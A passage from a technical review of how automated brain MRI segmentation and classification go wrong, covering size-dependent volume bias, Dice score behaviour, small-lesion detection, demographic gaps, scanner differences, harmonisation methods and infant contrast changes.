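Measured in millilitres, the errors of four programs were similar in patients and healthy people. FreeSurfer overestimated hippocampal volume by 0.63 ml in patients and 0.59 ml in healthy people, FIRST by 0.54 ml in both, and SynthSeg and FastSurfer by slightly less in patients. A roughly fixed surplus is a larger share of a smaller hippocampus, so the growing percentage error of these programs mostly reflects hippocampal size. There is little sign that they inflate shrunken hippocampi towards normal. HSF was the exception, adding 1.71 ml in patients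 and 1.27 ml in healthy people. It also measured the same average volume, 4.1 ml, in people with MCI and people with Alzheimer's disease, although manual tracing found a difference of about 10%.

### What a volume error does to a classifier

A simple classifier might call a hippocampus abnormal if it is smaller than the midpoint between the two group averages. With the manual volumes, that midpoint is 2.79 ml, and sensitivity and specificity are both 76% if volumes follow bell curves. If a hospital keeps this cutoff but measures with FreeSurfer, nearly everybody's hippocampus comes out larger, so sensitivity drops to 34% and specificity rises to 96%.

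Setting a new threshold of 3.41 ml on FreeSurfer's volumes brings sensitivity and specificity back to 72% and 73%. An error of nearly constant size is therefore mostly harmless as long as the same program is used in training and in use. HSF's error is more damaging because it removes most of the difference between the groups. Even with a threshold set on HSF's volumes, sensitivity and specificity would both be 59%.

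Reports that compare a patient with published norms can go wrong in the same way. The average hippocampal volume in Alzheimer's patients, 3.05 ml, is 1.2 standard deviations below FreeSurfer's healthy average, but only 0.2 below the healthy average from manual tracing. Carter, Surti and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Volume-based bias in automated measurements of lateral ventricle and hippocampal volumes* that nobody should calculate a patient's z-score from one program's volume and another program's norms.

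They also found errors that depend on the size of the structure, which no single correction removes. They compared three programs with manual tracing in people who had had a mild head injury but whose scans looked normal. For the lateral ventricles, measured in 20 people, FreeSurfer's result was about

FreeSurfer volume = 0.85 × manual volume − 1.76 ml

so it fell short by 3.3 ml when the true volume was 10 ml and by 5.5 ml when it was 25 ml. Another program, volBrain, behaved similarly and on average measured only 58% of the manual volume. A program with this bias would understate how far the ventricles have widened in a patient with dementia.

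The hippocampal results, from 50 people, are less secure. Carter and colleagues report that FreeSurfer overestimated large hippocampi and volBrain underestimated small ones. But the volBrain pattern depends on which measurement is used to predict the other. Predicting volBrain's volume from the manual one suggests that volBrain underestimates large hippocampi most, whereas predicting the manual volume from volBrain's suggests that it underestimates small ones most. Random error in both measurements produces this kind of contradiction, and there was plenty of random error, since the four human tracers agreed only moderately with one another. The participants were also 39 years old on average, and none had the severe atrophy of dementia.

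Ordinary patients' brains are harder to segment than those of research volunteers. Sghirripa and colleagues repeated their comparison on 29 people from a memory clinic in Oxford. Those with dementia had an average age of 81, compared with 74 in the ADNI sample. FreeSurfer produced no result for two of the 29. Average Dice scores against manual outlines were lower than in the ADNI sample, falling from 0.82 to 0.76 for Hippodeep, from 0.79 to 0.67 for SynthSeg and from 0.74 to 0.58 for HSF. On the left side, SynthSeg measured larger hippocampi in people with dementia (3.60 ml) than in people with MCI (3.28 ml), the opposite of what the manual outlines showed.

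Part of this decline probably comes from differences in the manual outlines, which different experts traced by different rules in the two datasets. Hippodeep underestimated hippocampal volume by 10% in ADNI's Alzheimer's patients but overestimated it by 37% in Oxford's dementia patients. The Oxford patients' older age alone is unlikely to explain this reversal. Hippodeep still ranked the Oxford patients well by volume, and its measurements had a correlation of 0.93 with the manual ones.

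### Why small structures get low Dice scores

The Dice score punishes the same mistake more heavily in a small structure than in a large one. Suppose a lesion is a sphere of radius r millimetres and the program draws its edge 1 mm too far in all round. The program's sphere then lies entirely inside the true one, and

Dice = 2(r − 1)³ / (r³ + (r − 1)³)

If a segmentation places the boundary of a sphere 1 mm too far inward all round, its Dice score is 2 × 729 / 1,729, or 0.84, for a radius of 10 mm and 2 × 8 / 35, or 0.46, for a radius of 3 mm. The small sphere scores lower because a far larger share of its volume lies within 1 mm of its surface. A segmentation with exactly the right volume but shifted 1 mm to one side also scores lower on the small sphere, at 0.75 compared with 0.93 on the large one.

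The effect depends on both the amount of diseased tissue and how it is divided up. One lesion of radius 10 mm has the same volume as 37 lesions of radius 3 mm, so with the same 1 mm error, two patients with the same lesion load could score 0.84 and 0.46. Errors of 1 mm are hard to avoid in real scans. Many of the FLAIR scans in ADNI have slices 5 mm thick, and a lesion 6 mm across may appear on only one or two of them.

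Dice also falls when a structure shrinks, even if the boundary errors stay the same. In Sghirripa and colleagues' ADNI sample, Dice was lower in Alzheimer's patients than in healthy people for every program, falling from 0.74 to 0.67 for FreeSurfer and from 0.84 to 0.80 for Hippodeep. If the hippocampus lost 24% of its volume but kept its shape, and the programs made the same boundary errors, the shortfall from a perfect Dice of 1 would grow by about 9%. That would account for around 40% of the fall in Dice for both programs. The rest could come from less accurate outlines, or from the hippocampus becoming thinner as it shrinks, which would increase its surface area relative to its volume.

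### Small lesions that programs miss

White matter hyperintensities are bright patches on FLAIR scans. They are common after 60 and usually come from disease of the brain's small blood vessels. Doctors grade them by eye on the Fazekas scale, from 0 for none to 3 for large merged areas. *Performance of five automated white matter hyperintensity segmentation methods* (Heinen, Steenwijk and colleagues, 2019) compared five older programs with manual outlines in 42 patients on six scanners. For all five, the Dice score, which measures overlap with the manual outlines, rose with the Fazekas grade. Two of them, kNN-TTP and Cascade, had low scores for different reasons.

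| Fazekas grade | Patients | Manual volume (ml) | kNN-TTP volume (ml) | kNN-TTP Dice | Cascade volume (ml) | Cascade Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 4 | 5 | 0.64 | 12 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 0.78 | 18 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 7 | 73 | 56 | 0.82 | 26 | 0.54 |

In grade 1 patients, kNN-TTP measured total lesion volume almost correctly but had its lowest Dice score, as expected for small lesions given how Dice is calculated. Cascade reported three times the true lesion volume in those patients and about a third of it in the most severely affected. It therefore showed a twofold difference between the mildest and worst patients when the true difference was 18-fold, which would mislead a doctor regardless of the Dice score.

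Researchers count lesions to separate missed lesions from imprecise edges. A 2016 competition on multiple sclerosis, which also causes white matter lesions, scored both kinds of error. In *Objective Evaluation of Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Segmentation*, Commowick, Istace and colleagues (2018) compared 13 programs' results on 38 patients with the consensus of seven experts. They found that lesion load explained 82% of the variation between patients in Dice score, averaged over all the programs.

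Commowick and colleagues attribute part of this to the arithmetic, but their lesion counts also point to real failures. They calculated the share of programs that found each lesion, regardless of how well the programs outlined it. Lesion volume explained 88% of the variation in that share, which was close to zero for the smallest lesions and close to 100% for large ones. The best program averaged an F1 score of 0.49 for finding lesions, while the weakest expert averaged 0.66. That difference matters in multiple sclerosis because doctors count lesions to diagnose the disease and count new ones to judge whether a treatment is working.

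The competition also included a patient with no lesions in the experts' consensus. Dice is not useful for such a case, because a single falsely marked voxel makes it zero. The programs marked between 0 and 522 lesions, with a total volume of up to 28 ml. One of the seven experts marked 11 ml.

Newer networks score higher but have the same weakness. Cathala, Roduit and colleagues (2026) tested their network, WHITE-Net, and ten other program versions on 224 scans from three collections, divided into quarters by lesion load. Across methods, Dice was lowest in the quarter with the smallest load and highest in the quarter with the largest. WHITE-Net and PGS varied least between quarters. The missed lesions were mostly small, and in the smallest quarter of lesions by size, nearly everything the programs marked was false.

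Cathala and colleagues counted a lesion as found if the true and predicted regions shared at least 10% of their combined volume. The sphere of radius 3 mm with a 1 mm error shares 30%, so it still counts as found. Only lesions with a radius below about 1.9 mm would fail because of such an error alone, so slightly misplaced edges are unlikely to explain most of the misses.

Some missed lesions result from a deliberate choice. WHITE-Net first estimates the lesion load, then sets its decision threshold accordingly. If it finds more than 5,000 lesion voxels, it keeps any cluster with an average probability above 0.5, but if it finds fewer than 300, it requires 0.8, so the test is stricter for people with little disease. On ADNI scans, WHITE-Net found 43% of lesions, and 89% of those it marked were real, while PGS found 70%, and 71% of those it marked were real. Their Dice scores, 0.62 and 0.67,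 reflect little of this difference. Cathala and colleagues defend the cautious setting for research, where false lesions would contaminate measurements of healthy tissue. It suits a study of early small-vessel disease less well, because such a study needs to find small lesions.

Relative volume errors become extreme when a brain has very little lesion volume. In a Swiss population sample where many people had few lesions, the program CAT12's error averaged 310 times the true lesion volume. In the other two collections, its average error was less than half the true volume.

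### Lesions and deep grey matter

A high lesion load raises the Dice score for lesions, but it is associated with worse segmentation of the structures around them. In *Reduced accuracy of MRI deep grey matter segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, de Sitter, Verhoeven and colleagues (2020) tested four programs on 21 patients and 11 healthy people, comparing the results with outlines on which at least two of three human raters agreed. For the thalamus, the brain's main relay station, all four programs had lower Dice scores in patients. FIRST scored 0.86 in healthy people and 0.81 in patients. Dice scores tended to be lower the more lesions a patient had, with rank correlations between −0.23 and −0.69 across the thalamus and two neighbouring structures.

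A lesion next to the thalamus can look like grey matter on a T1-weighted scan, which could cause segmentation errors. De Sitter and colleagues tried two methods that fill lesions with the brightness of healthy white matter before segmentation, but neither changed the results significantly. Dice also rose with the size of the structure. Shrinkage of the thalamus could therefore lower Dice in patients, because the same boundary error reduces the score more in a smaller structure. The study was too small to separate the effects of lesions and atrophy. The human raters disagreed with one another no more in patients than in healthy people, so unreliable outlines probably do not explain the lower Dice in patients.

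### Tests by sex and race

Training data can affect segmentation differently from classification, because the network must place thousands of boundary voxels instead of choosing one label. In *A Study of Demographic Bias in CNN-based Brain MR Segmentation*, Ioannou, Chockler and colleagues (2022) trained FastSurfer's network on sets of 140 white ADNI participants that were 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% women. They tested each version on 185 white women and 185 white men and scored 78 brain regions separately.

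In women, the network trained only on men did significantly worse than the one trained only on women in 53 regions. In men, the network trained only on women did significantly worse in 36. No region showed a significant difference in the opposite direction. Ioannou and colleagues did not correct for testing so many regions, but at their significance level chance would produce about one such result in 78 regions. The effect is therefore real, but it is small, since the largest loss in Dice score was about 0.04 and most whole-brain comparisons showed no significant difference.

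Even with equal numbers of men and women in training, the network segmented three regions significantly worse in women, with the largest gap in the inferior lateral ventricle. Dice scores for most regions were also slightly higher in men, whatever the training mix. A small gap of this kind is expected because women's brains are about 10% smaller, and the same boundary errors lower Dice more in a smaller region. For a region with a Dice score of 0.85 in men, the same errors would make the score about 0.005 lower in women.

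Race made a larger difference. When Ioannou and colleagues tested the same networks on groups of 36 people, Dice in some regions was up to 0.087 lower in Black women than in white women. No region was segmented significantly better in Black participants. All the training scans came from white people, but the reference outlines came from another automatic program, which may also work less well for Black people. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the gap comes from the training data and how much from the outlines.

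Danaee and colleagues avoided that problem by using an anatomist's manual outlines of the nucleus accumbens. They trained three networks and an atlas-based method separately on Black women, Black men, white women and white men, then tested every version on all four groups. Matching the sex of the training group to that of the test subject made no significant difference for any method. Matching race raised Dice by about 0.02 for the atlas-based method and about 0.01 for one network, UNesT. A second network, CoTr, improved only on the left side and only when both race and sex matched, and nnU-Net did not change significantly.

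The atlas-based method was the most sensitive, which is unsurprising because it depends most directly on its example brains. Among the networks, nnU-Net and CoTr train on rotated and rescaled copies of each scan, which widens the range of shapes in their training data, while UNesT's default training uses only mirror images and changes in brightness. That could explain why UNesT was more affected, though the networks differ in other ways too.

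Equal Dice scores did not guarantee that the models preserved volume differences between groups. In the manual outlines, the volume of the nucleus accumbens differed between Black and white participants and between men and women. The versions trained on a single group generally reproduced the sex difference, but all except one lost the race difference. All four versions of nnU-Net lost it, although their Dice scores had not indicated a problem. Since the participants were aged 22 to 35, the results do not show what happens when race, sex and atrophy combine.

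The one test covered here that checked for such gaps in tumour segmentation found none. In *VASARI-auto*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2024) used an nnU-Net to outline glioblastomas, an aggressive type of brain tumour, in 56 men and 44 women. The average Dice for the whole tumour was 0.95, with no significant difference by sex or by decade of age from 20 to 90. High scores are easier to reach on large tumours, since a sphere of radius 20 mm scores 0.92 even with its edge 1 mm too far in. Agreement was also easier because the reference outlines came from similar programs and were then corrected by hand.

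The scores varied so little that the comparison by sex would probably have detected a gap of 0.03. The comparison by age is much weaker because it splits 100 patients into seven groups by decade, and it could easily have missed a gap of 0.05 between two of those groups.

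## Scanner contrast and noise

Two scanners can produce noticeably different images of the same head, and a classifier can give different answers for them. When hospitals with different scanners also treat different kinds of patients, the resulting errors affect some groups more than others.

### One brain on four scanners

Seehafer, Schmill and colleagues (2025), in *Volumetry of Selected Brain Regions*, scanned ten healthy people with an average age of 27 on four machines on the same day. Brains do not change much in four hours, so consistent differences must come from the machines. The commercial program mdbrain measured the volumes, and the table gives the averages in millilitres.

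| | Philips 1.5 T | Philips 3 T | Siemens 1.5 T | Siemens 3 T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 1,215 | 1,233 | 1,313 | 1,302 |
| Grey matter | 695 | 711 | 740 | 771 |
| Right hippocampus | 3.93 | 4.04 | 4.26 | 4.31 |
| Right entorhinal cortex | 2.25 | 2.31 | 2.52 | 2.63 |
| Right lateral ventricle | 6.57 | 6.57 | 6.53 | 6.58 |

The right hippocampus measured 0.38 ml more on the Siemens 3 T machine than on the Philips 1.5 T one. That is more than the 0.31 ml difference between the ADNI averages for healthy people and people with MCI. Someone scanned first on the Siemens machine and later on the Philips one would appear to have lost 9% of the hippocampus, about as much as people lose in nine years of ordinary ageing after 60 or two and a half years of Alzheimer's disease.

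Scanner manufacturer affected measured hippocampal volume more than field strength did. Going from Philips to Siemens added 0.33 ml at 1.5 T and 0.27 ml at 3 T, while going from 1.5 T to 3 T added 0.11 ml on Philips and 0.05 ml on Siemens. But the study had only one machine of each kind, and each ran its own settings (the Siemens 3 T scan also had smaller voxels), so the settings may explain part of the manufacturer effect. Changing the head coil, the antenna around the patient's head, made little difference.

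The program also converts each volume to a percentile for the person's age, sex and head size. Seehafer and colleagues found that the percentiles agreed even less well between machines than the volumes did. The volunteers' hippocampal volumes had a standard deviation of about 0.4 ml, so an extra 0.38 ml would move a person from the 50th percentile to just above the 80th.

### Where the differences come from

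After a radio pulse, each tissue returns to its resting state at its own rate. A T1-weighted image shows differences in these rates as differences in brightness, and the scanner's timing settings control how strong the contrast is. Tissues recover more slowly at 3 T than at 1.5 T, so the same settings produce different contrast. The signal is also stronger relative to the noise at 3 T.

A change in contrast moves the border that a program draws between grey and white matter. The cortex is only about 2.5 mm thick, so shifting one border by a tenth of a millimetre changes the cortex's measured volume by 4%. The fluid in the ventricles is nearly black beside brain tissue on a T1-weighted scan, which probably explains why the ventricles measured the same on every machine.

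*Estimation of reference curves for brain atrophy* lists other sources of variation, including the scanner model, the software version and distortions in the magnetic fields that encode position. It also describes mixed evidence on field strength. One earlier study of people with epilepsy found no significant difference between field strengths in the hippocampus or amygdala, but found differences in the cerebellum, thalamus and precentral cortex. Standardised protocols such as ADNI's seem to help.

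A scanner's age can matter too. *Spatially-informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction* (2026) compared how often scanners' cerebellum measurements differed significantly from those of other scanners. The oldest Siemens models differed more often than the next generation did, but GE and Philips scanners showed no significant trend. Scanners with more scans also tended to differ more often, perhaps only because small differences reach significance more easily in large samples.

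Noise and motion vary between patients, even on the same machine. The T1-weighted scans in the four-scanner study took three to six minutes, and each image combines signals from the whole scan. Head movement during that time blurs the image and causes ripples across it. Young children and confused patients find it harder to lie still, so their images tend to be worse.

Cleaning up the training data does not solve this problem for those patients. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* describes Neuro-JEPA, a foundation model whose training data excluded about 5% of 1.64 million hospital scans because of severe noise, motion or missing tissue. Adding 25,000 of the rejected scans to a smaller training run produced a model that performed worse, which supports leaving such scans out of training. But the subgroup tests also used a curated dataset, which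 may have left out the patients with the worst images.

The filter compares each scan with a standard template and rejects those that match poorly. Brains with very unusual anatomy also match poorly, so the filter can wrongly reject good scans of them. The developers tried to limit these errors by inspecting the lowest-scoring scans and setting the cut-offs by eye.

### How scanners become linked to patient groups

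Suppose two hospitals each contribute 500 scans to a training set. One is a memory clinic with a Siemens scanner, where 70% of people have Alzheimer's disease, and the other is a general hospital with a Philips scanner, where 20% do. A network that ignored the brain and labeled every Siemens scan as Alzheimer's and every Philips scan as non-Alzheimer's would be right 75% of the time. At a third hospital, where a Siemens machine scans mostly healthy volunteers, the same network would be wrong about most people.

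Sites also differ in their patients' age, sex and ethnic background. If the general hospital's patients are mostly older women and its scans are noisier, a model will perform worse on older women, and this will look like an effect of age and sex unless the subgroup test separates the hospitals.

### Splitting a scan into anatomy and contrast

Achara and colleagues showed on ADNI that networks can identify a person's sex from a brain scan. If the networks did so partly by recognising scanners, correcting the contrast would remove some of the information they use. Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* by splitting each scan into an anatomy part and a contrast part.

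Two networks trained together produce the contrast part. One processes the images, and the other processes the scanner settings stored in each image file. Training pushes their outputs together when the image and settings come from the same scan, and apart when they do not. Each image becomes a list of 512 numbers that mostly describes how the scanner made it. For the anatomy part, another network redraws the scan, and training rewards it when the same patch of brain looks alike under different scanning protocols.

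Avci and colleagues then trained separate networks to predict sex, race and age from the raw scan, the anatomy part or the contrast part. The data came from ADNI, OASIS-3 and the Human Connectome Project (HCP), a study of healthy young adults. These are the results when they trained on all three datasets together:

| Input | Sex (balanced accuracy) | Race (balanced accuracy) | Age (average error, years) |
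|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scan | 0.96 | 0.91 | 3.9 |
| Anatomy | 0.96 | 0.93 | 4.4 |
| Contrast | 0.78 | 0.68 | 5.2 |

Networks predicted sex from anatomy alone as accurately as from the raw scan. Predictions from contrast were less accurate and mostly did not generalize to new data. When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another, balanced accuracy from contrast was between 0.50 (chance) and 0.59 in five of the six pairings. The network trained on ADNI and tested on OASIS-3 reached 0.70.

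Networks given anatomy instead of raw scans scored 0.61 to 0.89 in the same six tests. In three of them, they scored at least 0.08 higher than networks given raw scans. The largest gain, from 0.62 to 0.81, came when networks trained on ADNI were tested on HCP. Contrast therefore seems to have caused errors when networks were given raw scans from an unfamiliar source.

The age column makes contrast look more informative about age than it is. HCP participants average 29 years old, while those in ADNI and OASIS-3 average 75 and 72. Identifying a scan's dataset and guessing that dataset's average age would give an average error of about 5.4 years, close to the contrast network's 5.2.

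### How clean the split was

No method separates anatomy from contrast completely, so Avci and colleagues measured how much of each had leaked into the other. They trained linear models on scans of 500 OASIS-3 participants to predict anatomical volumes and the scanning protocol. The scans fell into 15 groups by scanner and protocol, so chance accuracy was 6.7%.

| Input | Protocol (balanced accuracy) | Volume inside the skull (R²) | Average error (cm³) |
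|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy part | 42.5% | 0.953 | 31 |
| Contrast part | 70.2% | 0.805 | 88 |
| Settings record only | – | 0.739 | 94 |

Anatomy and contrast were not fully separated. The anatomy part still predicted the protocol at six times the chance rate, and the contrast part held a good deal of information about head size, which matters here because it differs so much between the sexes.

The model in the bottom row had no access to the image. Avci and colleagues conclude that most of the head-size information in the contrast part did not leak from the image but reflects which people each protocol was used for. They may be right, although the record could also contain settings that technicians adjust for a large or small head. Either way, the contrast part's score of 0.78 for sex does not measure scanner physics alone.

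The failure on new datasets is better evidence that the signal was dataset-specific. Men have larger heads on average in every population, so leaked head size should have helped at least a little in every pairing of datasets, but several pairings showed no benefit.

The comparison also somewhat favours anatomy, because Avci and colleagues used a large 3D network for the raw scans and the anatomy part but a much smaller one for the 512 contrast numbers. They acknowledge that this may account for some of the difference. The results for race are less reliable than those for sex, since ADNI supplied only 84 Black participants.

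### Why predicting sex is different from a subgroup gap

If a network can identify sex from a scan, the scan contains that information, but a different network trained to detect Alzheimer's disease does not necessarily use it or make more errors in one sex. Juglan and colleagues' network identified sex almost perfectly in UK Biobank, but its brain-age errors there were nearly the same in men and women. Conversely, Evans' Index, a ratio of two widths that cannot identify anyone's sex, misses a much larger share of enlarged ventricles in women than in men.

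Using skewed training sets, Achara and colleagues showed that whether a classifier uses sex depends largely on its training data. Measuring a performance gap between men and women requires counting the classifier's errors separately for each sex.

The anatomy result limits what can be done about sex as a shortcut. Avci and colleagues point out that evening out contrast between scanners would leave most of the sex signal in place, because it comes from the shape and size of the brain. Removing the anatomical differences between men and women could also remove signs of disease, since ageing, sex and Alzheimer's disease affect many of the same structures.

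### Ages outside the training range

Avci and colleagues trained an age-prediction network on HCP, whose participants were between 23 and 36, and tested it on ADNI, where everyone was at least 55. Its average error was 42 years. ADNI participants average 74.7 years, so if the network underestimated everybody's age, its average prediction was about 32, which is within the age range it was trained on.

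Conversely, networks trained on ADNI or OASIS-3 overestimated the ages of HCP participants by 26 to 30 years. Their average predictions fell between 55 and 59, near the young end of their training data. The networks could interpolate between ages they had examples of, but could not extrapolate beyond them.

The HCP network had also learned very little about ageing. Its error on other HCP participants was 2.7 years, while guessing the average age for everyone would have given an error of about 2.8 years. Healthy brains show few visible changes on a scan between the ages of 24 and 35.

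Differences between scanners cannot explain much of the 42-year error. Using only the anatomy part raised the error slightly, to 44 years. A network trained on OASIS-3 had an error of 5.2 years on both OASIS-3 and ADNI, where the scanners also differed but the ages were similar. An Alzheimer's classifier trained on ADNI, which has a minimum age of 55, could likewise be unreliable for a 45-year-old with early-onset dementia.

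### One threshold for two field strengths

Scanner differences can shift a classifier's scores much as age does. Dsouza and colleagues compared A4-MR on ADNI's 1.5 T and 3 T scans and found no significant difference in AUC for either Alzheimer's disease or MCI. But with one threshold for all scans, sensitivity to Alzheimer's disease was 14.9 percentage points lower at 3 T, and the false-positive rate was 10.5 points lower. Both would fall if the classifier gave 3 T scans lower scores overall.

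The other models tested shifted more, with sensitivity falling by 15 to 22 points and the false positive rate by 19 to 26 points. If the scanner is the cause, a hospital that set its threshold on 1.5 T scans and then bought a 3 T machine would miss about 15 more of every 100 patients with the disease, and the model's AUC would not reveal the change.

The scanner may not be the only cause. All of the 1.5 T scans came from ADNI's first phase and the 3 T scans from later ones, and the images were processed differently. The phases may also have recruited somewhat different people. If the later participants were younger, age explains part of the field-strength shift. Otherwise, the two shifts could add up, making the classifier particularly likely to miss patients under 70 scanned at 3 T.

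### Models trained mostly on one make of scanner

Neuro-JEPA's developers tested it on cancer, hydrocephalus (excess fluid in the brain), swelling and dementia, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest AUC in each set of subgroups. Gaps between scanner makes appeared on T2-weighted and FLAIR scans, with less accurate results on makes other than Siemens. The developers attribute these gaps to pretraining data that came mostly from Siemens scanners, and regard them as realistic variation rather than systematic failure of the model.

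The predominance of Siemens scanners is a plausible cause of the gap but probably doesn't fully explain it, because it should have produced a gap on T1-weighted scans too. T2-weighted and FLAIR sequences may vary more between manufacturers than T1-weighted sequences do, or different departments may use different machines. The measure also tends to exaggerate the gap, because the difference between the best and worst of several groups grows by chance when some groups are small.

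Dsouza and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the manufacturer effect, although on prostate scans. Every model that used the whole image had an AUC 9 to 10 points lower on GE scans than on Siemens scans. Classifiers trained only on GE scans lost 10 to 18 points when tested on Siemens scans. The amount of data did not explain this, because a mixed-manufacturer training set of the same size worked as well as a Siemens-only one. When A4-MR used only the part of the image containing the prostate, the gap between GE and Siemens scans fell to 1.8 points and was not significant. The same fix may not work for brain scans, but the result suggests that much of what distinguishes one scanner's images from another's is in the background.

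### Statistical harmonisation

The usual way to remove scanner effects from measurements is a method called ComBat, which came from genomics. As *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025) sets out, it assumes that each measured volume is the sum of several parts:

volume = α + β × age + γ + δ × ε

Here α is the overall average, and β is the effect of age, to which researchers can add sex and other characteristics. The term γ is the amount that a site adds to every measurement, δ is how much the site stretches or compresses the spread, and ε is what remains of the individual's own variation. The method estimates all of these from the pooled data. It then subtracts γ, divides the remaining variation by δ, and puts the average and the age effect back:

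harmonised volume = (volume − α − β × age − γ) / δ + α + β × age

Estimates of γ and δ are unreliable for small sites, so ComBat uses an empirical Bayes step to pull each region's estimates towards the site's pattern across all regions.

Scanner differences become a problem when sites scan people of different ages. Suppose one hospital's patients average 60 years old, with a true average hippocampal volume of 4.0 ml, and a second hospital's patients average 80, with a true average of 3.2 ml. If the second hospital's scanner adds 0.3 ml to every measurement, its measured average is 3.5 ml.

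| | Average volume at 60 minus average volume at 80 |
|---|---|
| Truth | 0.8 ml |
| Measured | 0.5 ml |
| Harmonised without age in the model | 0 |
| Harmonised with the correct age effect | 0.8 ml |
| Harmonised with half the correct age effect | 0.4 ml |

When hospitals scan people of different ages, ComBat without age in the model treats the whole difference between the hospitals as a scanner effect and removes it, so the adjusted hippocampal volumes of 80-year-olds match those of 60-year-olds. With age in the model, ComBat can estimate the volume lost per year of age from the people within each hospital, and it attributes only the remaining difference to the scanner.

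That works only if ComBat estimates the age effect correctly. Hippocampal loss speeds up with age, so if the hospital with younger patients supplied most of the scans, a straight line fitted to the data would be too shallow. In the example, a line with half the correct slope would make ComBat raise the second hospital's volumes slightly when it should lower them, so harmonisation would make the data worse. ComBat-GAM, a variant, fits a curve instead of a line, which helps if the hospitals' age ranges overlap. If everyone at one hospital is 60 and everyone at the other is 80, no method can separate the effect of the scanner from the effect of age.

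Disease causes the same problem. *Robust-ComBat* (2026) points out that all versions of the method assume every site samples the same underlying population. A memory clinic and a volunteer study sample different populations. Including the diagnosis in the ComBat model preserves the difference between patients and healthy people, but a classifier's developers cannot fairly do that because the diagnosis is what the classifier has to predict.

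If a scanner stretches the spread by 25% (δ = 1.25) and Alzheimer's disease lowers volume by 0.6 ml, the formula gives a scan labelled "patient" a volume 0.12 ml lower than the identical scan labelled "healthy", so the diagnosis leaks into the harmonised data. *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024) finds that this kind of leakage drives the improvements from ComBat when diagnoses are unevenly spread across sites. The paper's alternative, PrettYharmonize, harmonises the data under each possible diagnosis and predicts from the subtle differences between the versions. It performed about as well as the methods that leaked.

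ComBat also adjusts measurements, not images (*Unified Multi-Site Multi-Sequence Brain MRI Harmonization Enriched by Biomedical Semantic Style*, 2026), so it cannot help a network that reads whole scans. Some networks instead redraw the image in a common style. *Evaluation of neuroCombat and deep learning harmonization for multi-site magnetic resonance neuroimaging* (2026) compares the two approaches in young people whose mothers drank alcohol during pregnancy and in a comparison group. Scans redrawn by a network called HACA3 looked more alike, but volumes still differed significantly between sites in the same regions as before. ComBat removed all the significant differences.

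The result is a reason not to judge harmonisation by eye. However, the test favoured ComBat, because ComBat adjusts site averages directly and the test checked whether those averages differed. The alcohol-exposed group still had lower intracranial volume after every harmonisation method.

### Domain randomisation

Harmonisation needs scans from every site in advance, so it cannot help with a patient from a scanner it has no data on. Domain randomisation tries to make a network indifferent to the scanner from the start. Hoffmann (2025), in *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis*, describes how it works for segmentation:

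1. Take a label map, a 3D image in which every voxel carries the name of its structure and nothing else. Move, rotate and warp it at random.
2. Draw a random brightness for each structure and paint the structure with it. White matter might come out black and the hippocampus white.
3. Damage the picture at random with noise, blur, uneven brightness and thick slices.
4. Give the picture to the network, compare its output with the label map from step 1, adjust the weights and start again with a new picture.

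Many of these synthetic training images are deliberately unlike anything a scanner could produce. The brightness of each tissue varies from image to image, so the network cannot rely on white matter being light and has to use shapes and relative positions. Each image is new, which makes the examples hard to memorise, and a few label maps can be enough for training.

In Hoffmann's comparison of published results, these networks usually ranked near the top on types of scan they had never trained on, but they were not always the most accurate. For adult brain segmentation, their average Dice score was 0.3 points out of 100 below that of the best competitor, which often differed between datasets. The largest shortfall was 2.3 points, in aligning repeat scans of the same person. Their main advantage was avoiding gross failures on difficult hospital scans, such as those with thick slices and tumours.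 Hoffmann helped to develop several of the methods compared, but the table includes results where they did worse than competitors.

Random contrast protects against changes in how an image looks, but not against changes in what an appearance means. Hoffmann gives the example of a model that has learned to link large ventricles with old age and is then given scans of children with Canavan disease, a rare inherited disorder that often enlarges the ventricles too. Random contrast would not stop the model from classifying those children as old. It also would not correct the model's probabilities when a disease is rarer in the clinic than in the training data.

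Training on synthetic scans with randomized contrast discards any information carried by brightness. White matter lesions stand out on a FLAIR scan only because they are bright, so a network trained this way can learn to find them only if the label maps mark them. Some details are also hard to synthesize realistically, which is why Hoffmann, Zöllei and Dalca (2025), in *Deep infant brain segmentation from multi-contrast MRI*, mix real scans with synthetic ones.

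Synthetic training images are also limited by the anatomy in their label maps. If the maps come from healthy young adults, the network learns what healthy young brains look like. Hoffmann argues that labelling errors cannot degrade training because each synthetic image matches its label map exactly, but that match does not correct for unrepresentative anatomy. Random warping makes structures larger or smaller, but it is unlikely to reproduce the particular pattern of dementia, in which the hippocampus shrinks while the ventricle beside it grows.

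SynthSeg was trained on synthetic scans with randomized contrast and noise, but it still wrongly measured the left hippocampus as larger in dementia than in mild cognitive impairment among Sghirripa and colleagues' memory-clinic patients.

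## Infants and children

Contrast differs between adult scans mostly because of the scanner and its settings. In a baby's first year, it also changes as the brain develops, and grey and white matter reverse in relative brightness. A program trained on adult scans can therefore fail on a good-quality scan of a healthy baby.

### The contrast reversal

Nerve fibres gain a fatty coating called myelin in early life, which brightens white matter on T1-weighted images. Newborns have little myelin, so their white matter looks darker than their cortex. After the first birthday, white matter looks brighter than cortex, as in adults. In between, at about 6 to 8 months according to Hoffmann and colleagues, the two tissues look almost alike. On T2-weighted images, the contrast reverses similarly but in the opposite direction.

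Myelin forms at different times in different parts of the brain, so a single scan can show both patterns. One four-month-old in the same study had bright cortex at the front of the brain and dark cortex at the back.

An atlas-based program built for adults combines a voxel's position with its brightness, which can lead it to mislabel a newborn's cortex. Suppose that, from position alone, a voxel in the cortex has an 80% chance of being cortex and a 20% chance of being white matter. The voxel is bright, and suppose that in adults this brightness is 20 times more common in white matter than in cortex. The odds of cortex then fall from 4 to 0.2, a probability of 17%, and the program wrongly labels the voxel as white matter even though the atlas places the cortex correctly.

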